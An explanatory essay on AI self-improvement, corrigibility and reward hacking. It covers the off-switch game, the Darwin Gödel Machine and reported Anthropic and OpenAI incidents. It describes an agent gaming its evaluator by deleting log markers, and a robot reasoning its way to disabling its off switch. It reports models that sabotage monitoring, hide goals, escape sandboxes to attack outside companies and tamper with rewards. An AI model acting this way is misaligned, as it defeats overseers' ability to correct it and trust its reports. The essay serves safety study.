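Suppose the chess program expects to win six games out of ten if it leaves itself alone and none if it changes its goal, because it would stop trying to win. A hedonistic agent scores the change ten out of ten, because its new utility function would give every outcome full marks. A realistic agent scores the change zero, because it judges the result by its current goal of winning. An ignorant agent sees no difference between the two options, because it assumes it will play the same way whatever change it makes.

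Everitt and colleagues prove that all later versions of a realistic agent will act as well as the original would have, judged by the original utility function. The proof assumes that the agent starts with the best possible strategy and knows what each change to itself would do, neither of which is true of real systems. Everitt and colleagues also warn that standard reinforcement learning (RL), which makes an agent maximise its reward at every step, can produce the hedonistic type of agent.

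The Gödel machine is a realistic agent, since it judges a new utility function by the old one. But it can keep its utility function and still not do what people wanted. The theorem doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the software that reports who won, because the program's utility function refers only to the reward it receives. Schmidhuber mentions a similar case, in which the best way to earn reward is to repeat one simple action forever. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and just repeat that action.

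Goal preservation protects bad goals as effectively as good ones. Suppose developers want a medical AI to improve patients' health, but give it a utility function that only counts how many patients are alive 30 days after treatment. When they notice the mistake, they try to install a better function. The corrected system would sometimes recommend an operation that carries more risk now but offers many more years of healthy life. It would therefore score lower under the current function, because fewer patients would survive the first 30 days. A realistic agent would resist the correction for the same reason it would resist sabotage.

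The same problem affects systems that people teach gradually. If each lesson changes the agent's utility function, the next lesson will make the agent worse as judged by its current function. An agent that is better at protecting its goals therefore has less use for a teacher. Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent taught this way to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

### The off-switch game

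One way to avoid this conflict is to give the machine a fixed goal that it doesn't fully know. Its goal is to do what a person wants, and it has to learn from the person what that is. A correction then becomes information about the goal instead of a threat to it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studied this idea with a simple model. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is *U*. The robot doesn't know *U*, but the person does, at least roughly. The robot can act at once, which may involve disabling its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

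Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the robot waits and the person always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot gains 3 by leaving its off switch alone, even though the action is probably good.

People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth:

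0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.3 × *e* × 10 = 7 − 10*e*

This is more than 4 only if *e* is below 0.3. With a less reliable person, the robot does better by ignoring the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

The model represents human error with the same sigmoid function that RLHF uses for people's choices. The person allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 10, the person gets a decision worth 10 points wrong 27% of the time and one worth 30 points wrong 5% of the time. The model therefore assumes that people make fewer errors when the stakes are higher, which is reasonable for choices they understand but doubtful for a superintelligence's plans.

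People can easily be too unreliable on unfamiliar subjects. The judges in Carro and colleagues' debate experiments had error rates above 30%, even in groups. Their task was different, but the robot in the example would do better without people who made errors that often. A superintelligence that wanted to help people could have a good reason, by its own calculation, to stop listening to them.

Developers could try to prevent this by making the robot less certain than it should be, since an overconfident robot is hard to correct. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an underconfident robot is of little use, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of options it has to choose from.

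### When the machine has little left to learn

The most serious objection is that the robot's reason for waiting disappears as it learns. In the example, the robot has reason to let the person decide only while the person has information that it lacks. If it learns that the action is good with probability *p*, where *p* is at least one half, waiting is better only when the person's error rate, *e*, is less than 1 − *p*, the probability that going ahead would be a mistake.

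| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Highest human error rate at which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 | 7 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain about what the person wants should wait only if the person never makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. If the person is not fully rational, a robot that is certain will disable the switch.

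The fading incentive is harmless if the robot has learned what people want, but dangerous if it is confident and wrong. For example, a robot that learns from people's approval might conclude that they want flattery. The robot's calculation looks the same whether it is right or wrong about what people want. The off switch matters most when the robot's beliefs are wrong, so the switch shouldn't depend entirely on those beliefs.

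The game also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, collect the information itself and then decide. Self-teaching provides such sources, so a system that learns from its own experience, as Silver and Sutton propose, would need its teacher less than one that learns only from people.

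A system like this could remain open to human instruction, but developers couldn't rely on its uncertainty alone. They would also need controls it cannot remove, or a goal that gives human authority some value in itself. Everitt and colleagues' result suggests that a realistic agent would pass such a goal on to its successors, if the developers specified it correctly the first time.

### Errors passed from one generation to the next

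None of these theories shows how much error would build up in practice. Suppose each generation of an AI system loses 1% of the original goals that remain. After 50 generations, about 61% of the original goals would be left (0.99⁵⁰). If checks caught and repaired nine in ten of these errors, each generation would lose only 0.1%, and about 95% would be left.

If each generation loses a share *d*, and checks repair a share *c* of that loss, the share left after *n* generations is (1 − *d*(1 − *c*))ⁿ. The table uses *d* = 1%.

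| Errors that checks repair | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| Half | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| Nine in ten | 99% | 95% | 90% |

These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured *d* for a real line of AI systems. "61% of the original goals" may not mean much, because losing one small part of a goal, such as a rule against deceiving people, could change everything else. It may be better to think of *d* as the chance that a generation goes badly wrong. The 61% is then the probability that none of the 50 generations does.

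The calculation also assumes a constant rate of loss. The rate could rise, because a system with slightly wrong goals may take less care over its successor's goals, which is how Anthropic fears misalignment could compound. It could also fall, if well-meaning systems find and repair errors they inherited. A perfect Gödel machine would preserve its original goals without repairing any errors in them, so if its first utility function left out a fifth of what people care about, its hundredth version would still leave that out.

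The least secure assumption is that the checks keep working. People or programs that catch nine errors in ten in today's systems may catch far fewer in systems much more capable than the checkers. If the checks work for 25 generations and then fail completely, about 76% remains after 50 generations instead of 95%, and every later generation loses the full 1%. Errors that the checkers share with the system are even harder to deal with, because the checks may never have caught them.

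## The Darwin Gödel Machine: self-rewriting judged by test scores

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. The system is a coding agent that edits its own software and then tests the new version on programming tasks.

A coding agent consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it. This software contains the model's instructions, the tools it can use and the order in which it works. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites this software but does not change the model. Its first agent was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing files and overwriting them whole.

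### One cycle

The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only the starting agent. Each cycle begins by picking a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to a weight, *w*:

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

Here *α* is the share of test tasks the agent solves and *n* is the number of working "children" it has. The first factor is larger for agents with high scores, and the second is larger for agents that the system has rarely used as parents. For example, an agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be chosen.

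Next, a separate language model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one improvement. People have instructed this model to suggest changes that would help with coding in general, not with that particular task. The parent receives the proposal as a programming job and edits its own code to produce a child.

The system then tests the child on 10 tasks and, if it does well enough, on 50 more. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. On SWE-bench, one of the two sets of tasks, about half of the children met this standard. The best agent's line of ancestors included two drops in score, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have ended that line before it produced the best agent.

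The system could not change the language model, the tasks and their tests, the formula for choosing parents, or the step that proposes improvements. Every agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with time limits and restricted internet access. In Gong and colleagues' notation, the updater *U* could change, because each new agent might do the next round of editing, but the evaluator *J* stayed fixed.

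### Scores and costs

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 cycles, each producing one new agent. On SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from open-source software projects, the starting agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best agent solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

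The improvements were fairly mundane. For example, one agent replaced the tool that overwrote whole files with a tool that edited specific text. Later agents made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best.

The researchers tested which parts of the system mattered by running versions with one part changed. The Polyglot scores in the table come from a sample of 50 tasks.

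| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The fourth row tests self-improvement. An editor that never got better still raised the SWE-bench score by 19 points, so letting the agents edit themselves added only 11 points of the full system's 30-point gain. The archive mattered more, since removing it lowered the final score by 27 points. The runs without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000 each, less than half as much as the full system, so the comparison doesn't show what they would have achieved with the same budget. However, Zhang and colleagues report that the fixed editor's gains tapered off early.

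The improved software sometimes worked well with other language models. It raised the SWE-bench score of the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5%. But the best Polyglot agent raised the scores of two other models by little more than one point each, so some of its changes may have mainly compensated for weaknesses in the model it evolved with.

The SWE-bench tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked. OpenAI said in February 2026 that this benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The 30-point gain is still more informative than the final score of 50%, because the starting agent used the same language model and had the same advantage from any problems the model had seen. But better editing tools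 could also help a model reproduce a memorised solution.

### A perfect score for deleting the evidence

The agents' language model sometimes wrote out a command and its result as plain text without running the command. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a public account by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, describes a log that showed passing results for tests that had never been run. The false log then became part of the model's input, so the model continued as if its code had passed.

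The researchers tried to make the system fix this fault. They gave each agent a score from 0 to 2, averaged over three SWE-bench tasks. An agent earned the first point by not making up tool use, and could earn the second only by actually using its tools. To detect made-up tool calls, the agent's software added special markers to the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in text the model had written itself, the model was imitating a tool call.

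Over 150 cycles, one agent scored 1.67 by legitimate means, such as removing invented results from the model's text. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its line of descent, but it did so by reward hacking. It deleted the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The detector then found no markers in the model's text and reported no inventions, even though the fault remained.

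The researchers had hidden the scoring program from the agents, and found that agents cheated this way more often when it was visible. Hiding it was not enough, because the program relied on markers that the agent's own code produced. A fixed evaluator is reliable only if the system also cannot alter the information the evaluator uses. For a system that rewrites its own software, that information can include logs, error reports and records of which tools it used.

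The cheating agent scored higher than the honest one, so people had to notice the problem. The archive records every change and which agent it came from, so the researchers could trace the perfect score to the edit that removed the markers. Sakana AI says this case was easy to detect but preventing such cheating needs more work. Detection was easy partly because the edit was short and the researchers knew what a real solution would look like. Neither might be true of a superintelligence's changes to itself.

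### People read the record but approved nothing

People chose the tasks, wrote the scoring rules and monitored the logs, but the system evaluated every change without human intervention. A person could have reviewed each new agent before it joined the archive, since the system produced only eighty in two weeks, or about six a day.

A reviewer might still have approved the edit that removed the markers, because a comment in the code described it as a switch to a "structured format instead of text markers", which sounds like routine tidying. The suspicious score gave the researchers a reason to look more closely. Reading the record afterwards can therefore catch things that approval in advance would miss, as long as the damage is reversible. Here it was, because the agents stayed in a sandbox and nobody used them for real work. If an agent like this were already running a company's software,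 its successors might have built on the bad change before anyone read about it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring designs in which one part of the system can evaluate and halt the rest, and the agent cannot modify that part. For this to work in the marker experiment, the protected part would have had to include the code that wrote the log.

### Successors that change how they improve

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent with a better coding score is also better at improving itself. This is plausible because editing its own software is a coding task, but getting better at writing poetry would not make an agent better at editing its code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove this assumption. A hyperagent combines a "task agent", which does the work, with a "meta agent", which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The system can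 therefore change its procedure for proposing improvements, which people had fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The researchers tested hyperagents on Polyglot and on two tasks outside ordinary coding: predicting whether conferences had accepted AI research papers, and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. All scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and the earlier system's Polyglot score started at 0.142.

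| Task | Starting agent | Best hyperagent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | 0.084 | 0.267 | 0.307 (Darwin Gödel Machine) |
| Paper review | 0.000 | 0.710 | 0.630 (reviewer designed by people) |
| Robot rewards | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.348 (default reward function) |

The improvement in paper review scores looks larger than it was, because the starting agent scored zero for putting its answers in the wrong format, and a version that accepted almost every paper scored 0.49. Hyperagents clearly beat the original Darwin Gödel Machine on paper review and robot rewards. But when people adapted the older system to these tasks by hand, it scored 0.590 on paper review and 0.348 on robot rewards, and Hyperagents' remaining lead was not statistically significant.

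The best evidence that the improvement procedure itself got better comes from moving it to a new task. The researchers took meta agents that had developed on paper review and robot rewards and used them to produce graders for olympiad mathematics solutions. After 50 cycles, the best graders from these agents scored 0.620, compared with 0 for those made by the original meta agent. The transferred meta agents had acquired useful general habits. One had kept notes on its earlier versions, such as that a reviewer was too harsh and that a later correction had made it accept 94% of papers.

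This head start mattered less over a longer run. After 200 cycles in which the meta agents could keep changing, hyperagents with earlier experience scored 0.640 and those starting from scratch scored 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. Progress also levelled off within a few hundred cycles. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement, the key step in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

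*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes two other successors that changed different parts of the design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the productivity of an agent's whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-agent rewrites its own tools while it works on a task.

The hyperagents project kept most of the earlier safeguards. The agents ran in sandboxes without general internet access, under limits on time and computing resources. The researchers withheld the final test tasks from them, logged every change and supervised the experiments. In the main experiments, the system could not change the evaluator, the task data, the language model, the number of cycles or the rule for choosing parents. A side experiment let it rewrite that last rule, starting from random choice. It averaged 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the human-designed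 rule, but these differences were not statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues describe the fixed evaluator as both a safeguard and a limit on progress, and they propose letting future systems change it. The deleted markers are a strong reason not to, because an agent had already defeated an evaluator it could not edit. If it could edit the evaluator, it could change its score directly.

Making the improvement procedure editable may also have removed a useful protection. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) found that a bad set of tests can leave a lasting fault in an agent's successors, often even after further evolution on clean tests. They also found that hyperagents were vulnerable to this, while the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine resisted it. The older system probably resisted because it had a fixed instruction to propose only general improvements.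 People wrote that instruction once and approved nothing afterwards, but it seems to have constrained every later change.

### Few measurements of safety

Sandboxes and logs limit the harm an experiment can do, but they don't measure whether the agents become less safe as they improve. Zhang and colleagues report finding no harmful or malicious behaviour in the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, and say the changes focused on coding ability. This is reassuring about what the agents did in the experiments, but it doesn't show whether the final agent would refuse a harmful request as often as the first one.

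Surveys from 2026 suggest that this gap is common. Only 60 of the 1,250 papers that Chen and colleagues collected, or about 5%, fall into the category that covers theory, limits and safety. This figure only indirectly indicates how many papers measure safety, because papers in other categories may include safety tests and many of the 60 may not. Chen and colleagues also describe measurement good enough for governance as the field's "most underpopulated niche". Pu and colleagues looked at systems that reuse a revised improvement procedure and found that evaluations focus more on gains in ability than on whether the systems still respect their constraints and people can still intervene effectively.

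Higher scores cannot fill this gap, because Shao and colleagues' tests of refusals showed that an agent can become less safe as it learns. A similar test of the Darwin Gödel Machine would probably have been affordable. Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so a safety test of that size on the first and last agents would have added about 3% to the cost of the run.

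## Reward hacking in training at Anthropic and OpenAI

The researchers who caught a Darwin Gödel Machine agent deleting evidence of its own fault had only about 150 agents to check. The companies that train frontier models have far more attempts to check, and they leave most of the grading to programs and other models. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that models had learned to cheat this kind of grading, and that the cheating was probably connected to much worse behaviour in other situations.

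### How a model learns to cheat

The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that reward hacking has become a more serious risk now that models can reason about how they are graded. Early cases were simpler. About a decade ago, a program playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same bonus targets instead of finishing the race.

Coding tasks offer simpler ways to cheat. Suppose a model has to write a function that finds the median of a list. A test script runs the function on several lists and stops with an error if any result is wrong. The model earns a reward of 1 if the script finishes without an error. It can earn this by writing a correct function, or by adding a line that ends the script and reports success before it checks any results.

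Training strengthens whatever earned the reward. Suppose the model works honestly in 99% of its attempts and earns the reward in a tenth of those, and uses the early exit in the other 1% and always earns the reward. If each round of training copied the mix of rewarded attempts, the share of cheating would go from 1% to 9% after one round, 50% after two and 91% after three. If a mistake in the tests makes the task impossible to do honestly, training rewards only cheating.

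A programmer who read one of these programs would see the trick immediately. The automatic check records only a 1.

### Anthropic's November 2025 study

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. Its 21 researchers included people from Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, CyberScoop reported in *New research finds that Claude breaks bad*. "Emergent misalignment" is broad misbehaviour caused by training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

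The researchers started with a model that had only learned to predict text. They told it about ways to cheat, either by training it further on AI-written documents that described these methods or by putting hints in its instructions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning (RL) on some of the coding tasks Anthropic used to train its real models.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the researchers as saying they were surprised that other kinds of misbehaviour appeared at exactly the same point in training. The model cooperated with malicious users, tried to disrupt monitoring and framed colleagues in staged scenarios. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their own study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misalignment.

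When asked about its goals, the model also wrote a private plan to hide its aim of hacking Anthropic's servers, then gave a reassuring answer about helping people. In another test, a group of hackers offered to free it from its restrictions in exchange for secret access to a customer database. It refused, but in its reasoning it attributed the refusal to the risk of getting caught.

The researchers tried several remedies:

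| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| RLHF on ordinary chat requests | Good behaviour in chat, continued misbehaviour when working as an agent |
| RLHF on more varied requests | Effective |
| Removing examples of cheating from the training data | No help |
| Fixing the tasks so that cheating doesn't work | Effective |
| Strict instructions not to cheat | More misbehaviour |
| Instructions that permit cheating | Misbehaviour close to the original level, though the model still cheated |

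The first result is the most troubling for human instruction. Training on people's preferences about chat answers improved the behaviour people were most likely to look at and left the rest unchanged. Developers who tested the model by talking to it would have thought the problem was solved.

According to Mowshowitz, the effect shrank in proportion as cheating worked less often, and was roughly half as large when cheating worked only half the time. A few flawed tasks in a large collection might therefore do limited damage.

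### Why permission reduced the spread

The researchers call the last remedy in the table "inoculation prompting". During training, they added a sentence to the instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this case. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that Anthropic already uses the method to train Claude, as a backstop for cheating that the company fails to detect.

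The usual explanation is that the same cheat can come from different dispositions, and the instructions affect which of them training strengthens. In the human writing that models are trained on, people who break rules for gain tend to do other bad things too. Rewarding a cheat that the instructions forbid favours that sort of character. If the instructions permit the cheat, an obedient character would produce the same code, so rewarding it need not strengthen a disposition to break rules.

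A toy calculation shows how much difference permission to cheat can make. Suppose a model begins as 90% obedient character and 10% rule-breaker. The rule-breaker cheats 90% of the time regardless of instructions. The obedient character cheats 1% of the time when the instructions forbid it and 80% of the time when they allow it. If the model cheats, the chance that the cheat came from the rule-breaker is 91% when cheating is forbidden but 11% when it is allowed, barely above the initial 10%. Rewarding the cheat pushes the model in a similar direction, though training doesn't literally do this calculation.

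In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested the method on an openly available model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, and the hints included the early exit described above. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat. When the instructions permitted cheating, models that cheated scored about the same on misalignment as models that didn't.

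They then tried giving the permission before RL, by training the model on about 56,000 AI-written documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to endorse this view and maintained it in debates and under hostile questioning. But once it had learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had received no permission, so its stated opinion of cheating was a poor predictor of how further training would affect it.

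Giving a model permission to cheat is not a dependable remedy either. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit, and Anthropic reports that longer training weakened the effect in some cases. Permission can stop a small cheat from leading to wider misbehavior, but it does nothing about an act that is harmful in itself. The AI safety researcher Oliver Habryka made this point sarcastically in an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, suggesting that developers could tell a model it is fine to disempower humanity so that it won't turn cruel when it does.

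In the November 2025 study, researchers told the model how to cheat, so the study can't show how often a model would discover such tricks unaided. The tests of misbehaviour were also mostly staged, so they are weak evidence about how often a real product would behave the same way.

### A model trained on 80 flawed tasks

A follow-up study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), came closer to commercial training. It trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's larger models, on 80 of the company's real training environments, each made up of a task, the tools for doing it and the program that grades the result. Models had cheated in some of the environments during actual training, and reviewers had found that the others were open to cheating.

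In simulations of recent security incidents, the resulting model broke out of its isolated environment and attacked outside companies' systems to steal an answer key. The version from before this training never did this. The trained model also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making biological weapons when a grader seemed likely to reward it.

However, it appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research, which the model in the 2025 study had done. The two experiments therefore differ on how broadly the misbehavior extends, but both show that a model trained this way can do serious harm while pursuing a task.

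This narrower kind of misalignment is harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, points out that the model's overall score in an automated alignment audit improved slightly after it learned to cheat. Giving it impossible tasks, however, raised its rate of cheating from 37% to 97%. To catch a model like this one, an audit has to include situations where cheating would benefit the model.

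### What Anthropic found in its own training

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Staff noticed these habits early enough to return to a version from before they developed and change the training environments that had encouraged them.

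By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes to them for about a month in April and rebuilt the software behind them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings.

Anthropic had also accidentally trained some models on their "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers try to avoid grading this text because doing so may teach a model to hide its reasoning. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* speculates that checking 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have revealed the mistake. This is plausible for common faults. If a fault affects 3% of samples, 100 random samples have a 95% chance of including at least one case, but if it affects one in 1,000, the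 chance is only about 10%.

### OpenAI's pause

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them during internal cybersecurity tests and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and four unnamed outside services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names reward hacking as a main cause of the incident, since the agents were trying to obtain the answers to a test instead of solving it. OpenAI reviewed an earlier training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible and found that complex cheating had become more frequent as the run went on. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a software package obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI thinks this reinforcement may have made the model more likely to use similar methods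 in July, which fits Anthropic's experiments.

An OpenAI team noticed disallowed internet access in late May, but the staff who handled a related security problem on July 5 didn't know how significant it was. OpenAI had automatic monitors on many of its large training runs, but not on the tests that led to the attack. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

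On July 20, OpenAI shut down the service that ran models' code during training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In late August, its largest planned RL run was still on hold.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the wider monitoring that followed. Small detectors monitor a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough AI investigators. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The role of people in this system is to stop runs, and they do so only after an automated alert. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all RL and testing in which models above a certain capability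 use tools. It adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running those models.

On August 7, preliminary evidence that Astra, a new class of models, might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions. In the following week, computing power for RL on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, as OpenAI reported in September. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

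The two percentages have different bases, which is why they look inconsistent. They imply that other models were already using nearly three times as much computing power as Astra, so a small percentage rise in their use could replace most of what Astra lost. Total computing for the RL work in OpenAI's analysis fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that computing power is flexible and will be put to other uses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats the same numbers as evidence that a restriction achieves little, even inside a company that wanted it to work.

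That criticism is partly unfair, because the restrictions were meant to move one dangerous class of model into more secure environments, and they did reduce its training. But a rule that covers one class of model shouldn't count as a general slowdown, and later pledges to slow down could have the same problem.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated environments. Some of the riskiest environments stayed out of use until people could review them.

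### Closer inspection or better rewards

One conclusion from these events is that people have to look more closely at training. Staff saw the disclaimers in February early enough to undo them, but OpenAI didn't notice the rise in cheating until it reviewed the run afterwards. Checking a modest sample of grading inputs might have exposed Anthropic's mistake with the chain of thought.

But people can inspect only a tiny part of the material. When Anthropic searched for further incidents in 2026, its first scan covered about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 working years. Claude reviewed them instead. Anthropic also found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer.

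In a later assessment, Anthropic found that one set of AI monitors would have missed its most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the real internet as a simulation. Pachocki writes that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning, because the models are getting better at manipulating it and can do more without written reasoning.

The other conclusion is that developers should fix what training rewards. In the November 2025 study, removing the opportunity to cheat worked, but ordinary human feedback improved only the chat answers. OpenAI has started to use more graders that assess how a model completed a task and reward it for stopping safely or asking for clarification when the task is broken, so that cheating is not the only way to earn reward on an impossible task.

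Anthropic has some evidence that better training helps. In a recreation of its most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. In a separate test, adding more alignment training to RL reduced the biased reasoning behind that incident. Still, 30% is far too high, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause in its training. Cheating is probably one of several sources of such behaviour.

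Mowshowitz doubts that developers can "just fix" the environments. A company might reduce the share that are faulty from 10% to 1%, but it won't reach zero, and more capable models will be better at finding the faults that remain. A commenter on the essay replied that developers only need to make cheating less rewarding on average than honest attempts. Suppose an undetected cheat earns a reward of 1, a detected one earns −1, and an honest attempt has a 10% chance of earning 1. Cheating then has the higher expected reward only if the chance of detection is below 45%.

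This helps during training, but as another commenter objected, it could teach a model to cheat only when the model expects to get away with it. Punishing detected cheating might also teach a model to avoid the detector. Anthropic says it modified its RL monitor to avoid giving models that incentive.

The evidence favours better rewards over more human grading of answers, but people still have to find the faulty rewards. The best way is to inspect the environments, because a model may attempt the same task thousands of times, and one faulty grader affects every attempt. People also need to read a random sample of attempts, since a task can look sound until a model finds a way to get the reward without doing it. Both jobs take much less work than grading every answer, and Anthropic's experience suggests that the people doing them need enough time and authority to keep a flagged environment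 out of use.

Inspection has the same limit as human grading, because a model that programs much better than its reviewers could exploit a fault that none of them understands. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so people may come to depend on one model to find out what another has done.

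## How much AI research is now done by AI

Inspecting training is one of the jobs that people at Anthropic and OpenAI still do themselves. In 2026 both companies published figures on how much of their other research work they have handed to AI. The figures measure different things, from lines of code to computer time. Most come from the companies' own records, and an AI model often did the rating.

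### Lines of code and levels of automation

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In an October securities filing, Anthropic said Claude made over 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Part of the later increase may come from a difference in what the company counted. Its leaders had already estimated 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code, which the 80% figure leaves out.

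If anything, the 80% is too low. Anthropic's method for tracing lines to Claude has gaps, and the other 20% includes files that ordinary software generated. But a line count is a poor guide to who did the research. If an engineer decides in an afternoon to change how a project stores its data, and Claude writes 5,000 lines to make the change, all 5,000 are counted as Claude's.

The amount of code has grown even faster than Claude's share of it. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the October filing puts the figure for the third quarter at more than 45 times. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

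Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) tries to cover all of research and development, not just the code. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it.

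The research group Epoch AI developed the rating scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

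Claude both did the work and rated it, so lenient ratings would inflate the result. The scale also has discrete steps, so if many kinds of task were just below AL4 in February, a modest gain in ability could have moved a quarter of them up to it. Doing 26% of the work also doesn't mean making 26% of the progress, because one good decision about what to build can matter more than hundreds of routine tasks.

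### Reaching a goal and choosing one

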